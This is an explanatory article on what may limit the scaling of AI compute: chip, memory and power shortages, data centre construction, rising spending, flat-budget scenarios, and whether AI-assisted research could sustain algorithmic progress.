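Shortages could slow AI long before physics does. Dylan Patel, the head of SemiAnalysis, named processors, memory and power as the three main bottlenecks in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* (2026). A shortage of any one limits how much of the others a company can use. A million Rubin processors, for example, need eight million stacks of memory, without which their arithmetic circuits would sit idle. Manufacturers must also join the processors and memory in one package, and TSMC is rapidly expanding its capacity to do this.

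The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is still growing fast, but growth has slowed from about sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI.

Electricity needs have grown even faster. The data centres OpenAI rents had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. A gigawatt can supply roughly a million American homes. OpenAI expects to have more than ten gigawatts in 2027. If its capacity kept tripling every year, it would reach about 460 gigawatts at the end of 2030, close to the average electricity use of the whole United States.

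The world could supply AI with far more electricity than it does now. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, estimated that AI chips used 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity and that their share might rise a hundredfold. If the share tripled every year, that rise would take just over four years.

The immediate difficulty is building data centres quickly enough. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build and needs permits and a grid connection, so work on those due in 2027 is well under way. In November 2026 SemiAnalysis described the American construction planned for 2027 as largely "locked in" but 2028 as less secure. It called a prolonged freeze on permits in Texas the biggest single risk.

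### A larger share of the world's chips

The leading companies have been able to grow faster than the supply of chips because they started with a small share of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. Even with xAI and the AI labs of Google and Meta included, the total was probably below half. The rest went to smaller developers, to systems that recommend videos and ads, and to AI for fields such as biology.

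OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world's grew about threefold. At those rates, a company's share of the total grows by a third each year. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the world's AI chips and both grew that fast, they would have 47% after three years and 84% after five. They would need 112% after six years, so before then their growth has to slow to the industry's pace or the industry has to speed up.

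Speeding up would take a lot of money. Epoch AI expected spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year during 2026, almost 1% of world output. The largest cloud companies were already spending most of their operating profits on it. Once the leading developers had no more chips to take from other users, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year to keep their computing power growing fourfold a year, even allowing for better chips. Doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 gives $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI had begun to make the whole economy grow dramatically faster.

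The cost of single training runs supports the same conclusion. If that cost keeps growing 3.5-fold a year from Grok 4's $500 million in 2025, the largest run of 2030 will cost about $260 billion. For comparison, OpenAI's president said the company would spend $50 billion on all its computing in 2026.

Growing revenue could delay the limit by paying for more chips. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, but no company can triple its revenue every quarter for long.

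### If spending stopped rising

If companies kept their training budgets constant, training compute would grow only as fast as chips improved. The table uses Epoch AI's rates for training compute and performance per dollar. In the second row, budgets grow by 70% a year, the recent rate for the largest cloud companies.

| | Growth per year | Growth over five years | Time to grow 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
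| Recent trend | 5-fold | 3,100-fold | 2.9 years |
| Budgets grow 70% a year | 2.5-fold | 104-fold | 5 years |
| Budgets stay the same | 1.49-fold | 7-fold | 11.5 years |
| Budgets and chips stay the same | none | none | never |

The slowdown in the third row is severe, but it isn't a stall, because training compute would still grow as fast as it did before 2010.

Growth in total computing power would slow more gently than the table suggests, because companies keep their old chips when they buy new ones. Suppose yearly purchases of computing power have been growing 2.5-fold and the latest year's purchases count as 1. The previous two years' purchases then count as 0.4 and 0.16, and the whole stock, including earlier years, comes to about 1.67. If spending then stays flat, the same money buys 1.49 the next year. The stock grows by 89% that year, then by 70% and 62% in the following two years,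 before its growth settles towards 49% a year. Developers could use the growing stock for larger runs, for more experiments or to serve more customers.

The effect on algorithms is harder to predict. Some of their past gains depended on scale. Gundlach and colleagues' curves imply that if compute kept growing at its recent rate for five more years, the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM would become about 23 times as large, but with flat budgets it would only about double. Slower growth in compute might also hinder new inventions. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, observe that algorithmic progress has always occurred while compute was growing, so nobody knows how well it would continue without that growth.

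With flat budgets, AI would advance at roughly a quarter to a little over half of its recent pace, measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute. This assumes that algorithmic efficiency is improving threefold a year, near the middle of the usual estimates for training on text. On the recent trend, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. With flat budgets, it would grow 4.5-fold in the extreme case where algorithms improve as fast as ever. In the opposite case, where algorithmic progress depends entirely on growth in compute and slows in proportion, it would grow only about twofold.

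There is some reason to expect a result above the bottom of that range. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's text prediction 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. The target stayed the same, so the gain didn't require ever larger training runs. But the people who made those improvements had more computing power for experiments every year.

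Learning methods may also be able to improve a lot, despite Dettmers's view of the transformer. Forethought estimates that a human brain does the equivalent of about 10²⁴ FLOP in a lifetime of learning, 1/500 of the amount used to train Grok 4. The comparison is loose, because a language model learns far more facts than a person does, and a person's brain starts with a structure shaped by evolution. Still, it suggests that a learning system can get good results with much less arithmetic than today's models use.

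### Could AI do the research instead?

80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* (2025, updated October 2026) argues that spending on computing and research can't keep growing at its current rate much beyond 2030, and that after that, either AI will be good enough to keep its own progress going or progress will slow.

In a model by Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. Other forces work against this loop, above all the tendency of good ideas to become harder to find. Progress can speed up without more chips or more human researchers only if the loop is strong enough to overcome those forces. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, for this to happen, a one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

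Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the actual figure is 9%, based on how much AI engineers say coding agents help them. Compounded over the 14 points that AI gains in a year, 9% per point makes research 3.3 times as productive, whereas 15% makes it 7.1 times as productive. If computing power stayed flat, a loop of the current strength would therefore slow the decline in progress but not prevent it. The estimate is shaky because people are poor judges of their own productivity, but the researchers see signs that the benefit per point is increasing. They don't rule out that AI could pass the threshold soon.

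Dettmers thinks that even a superintelligent machine would soon run into the same limits as people, because improving anything takes resources. He argues that it couldn't do much to speed up the manufacturing and testing of new memory chips. This argument is stronger for factories than for algorithms, which researchers can change without building anything, though they still have to test them. If researchers spend half of a project waiting for training runs to finish, an AI that did the other half instantly would only double the project's speed. To go faster, it would need more chips or a way to learn as much from fewer experiments.
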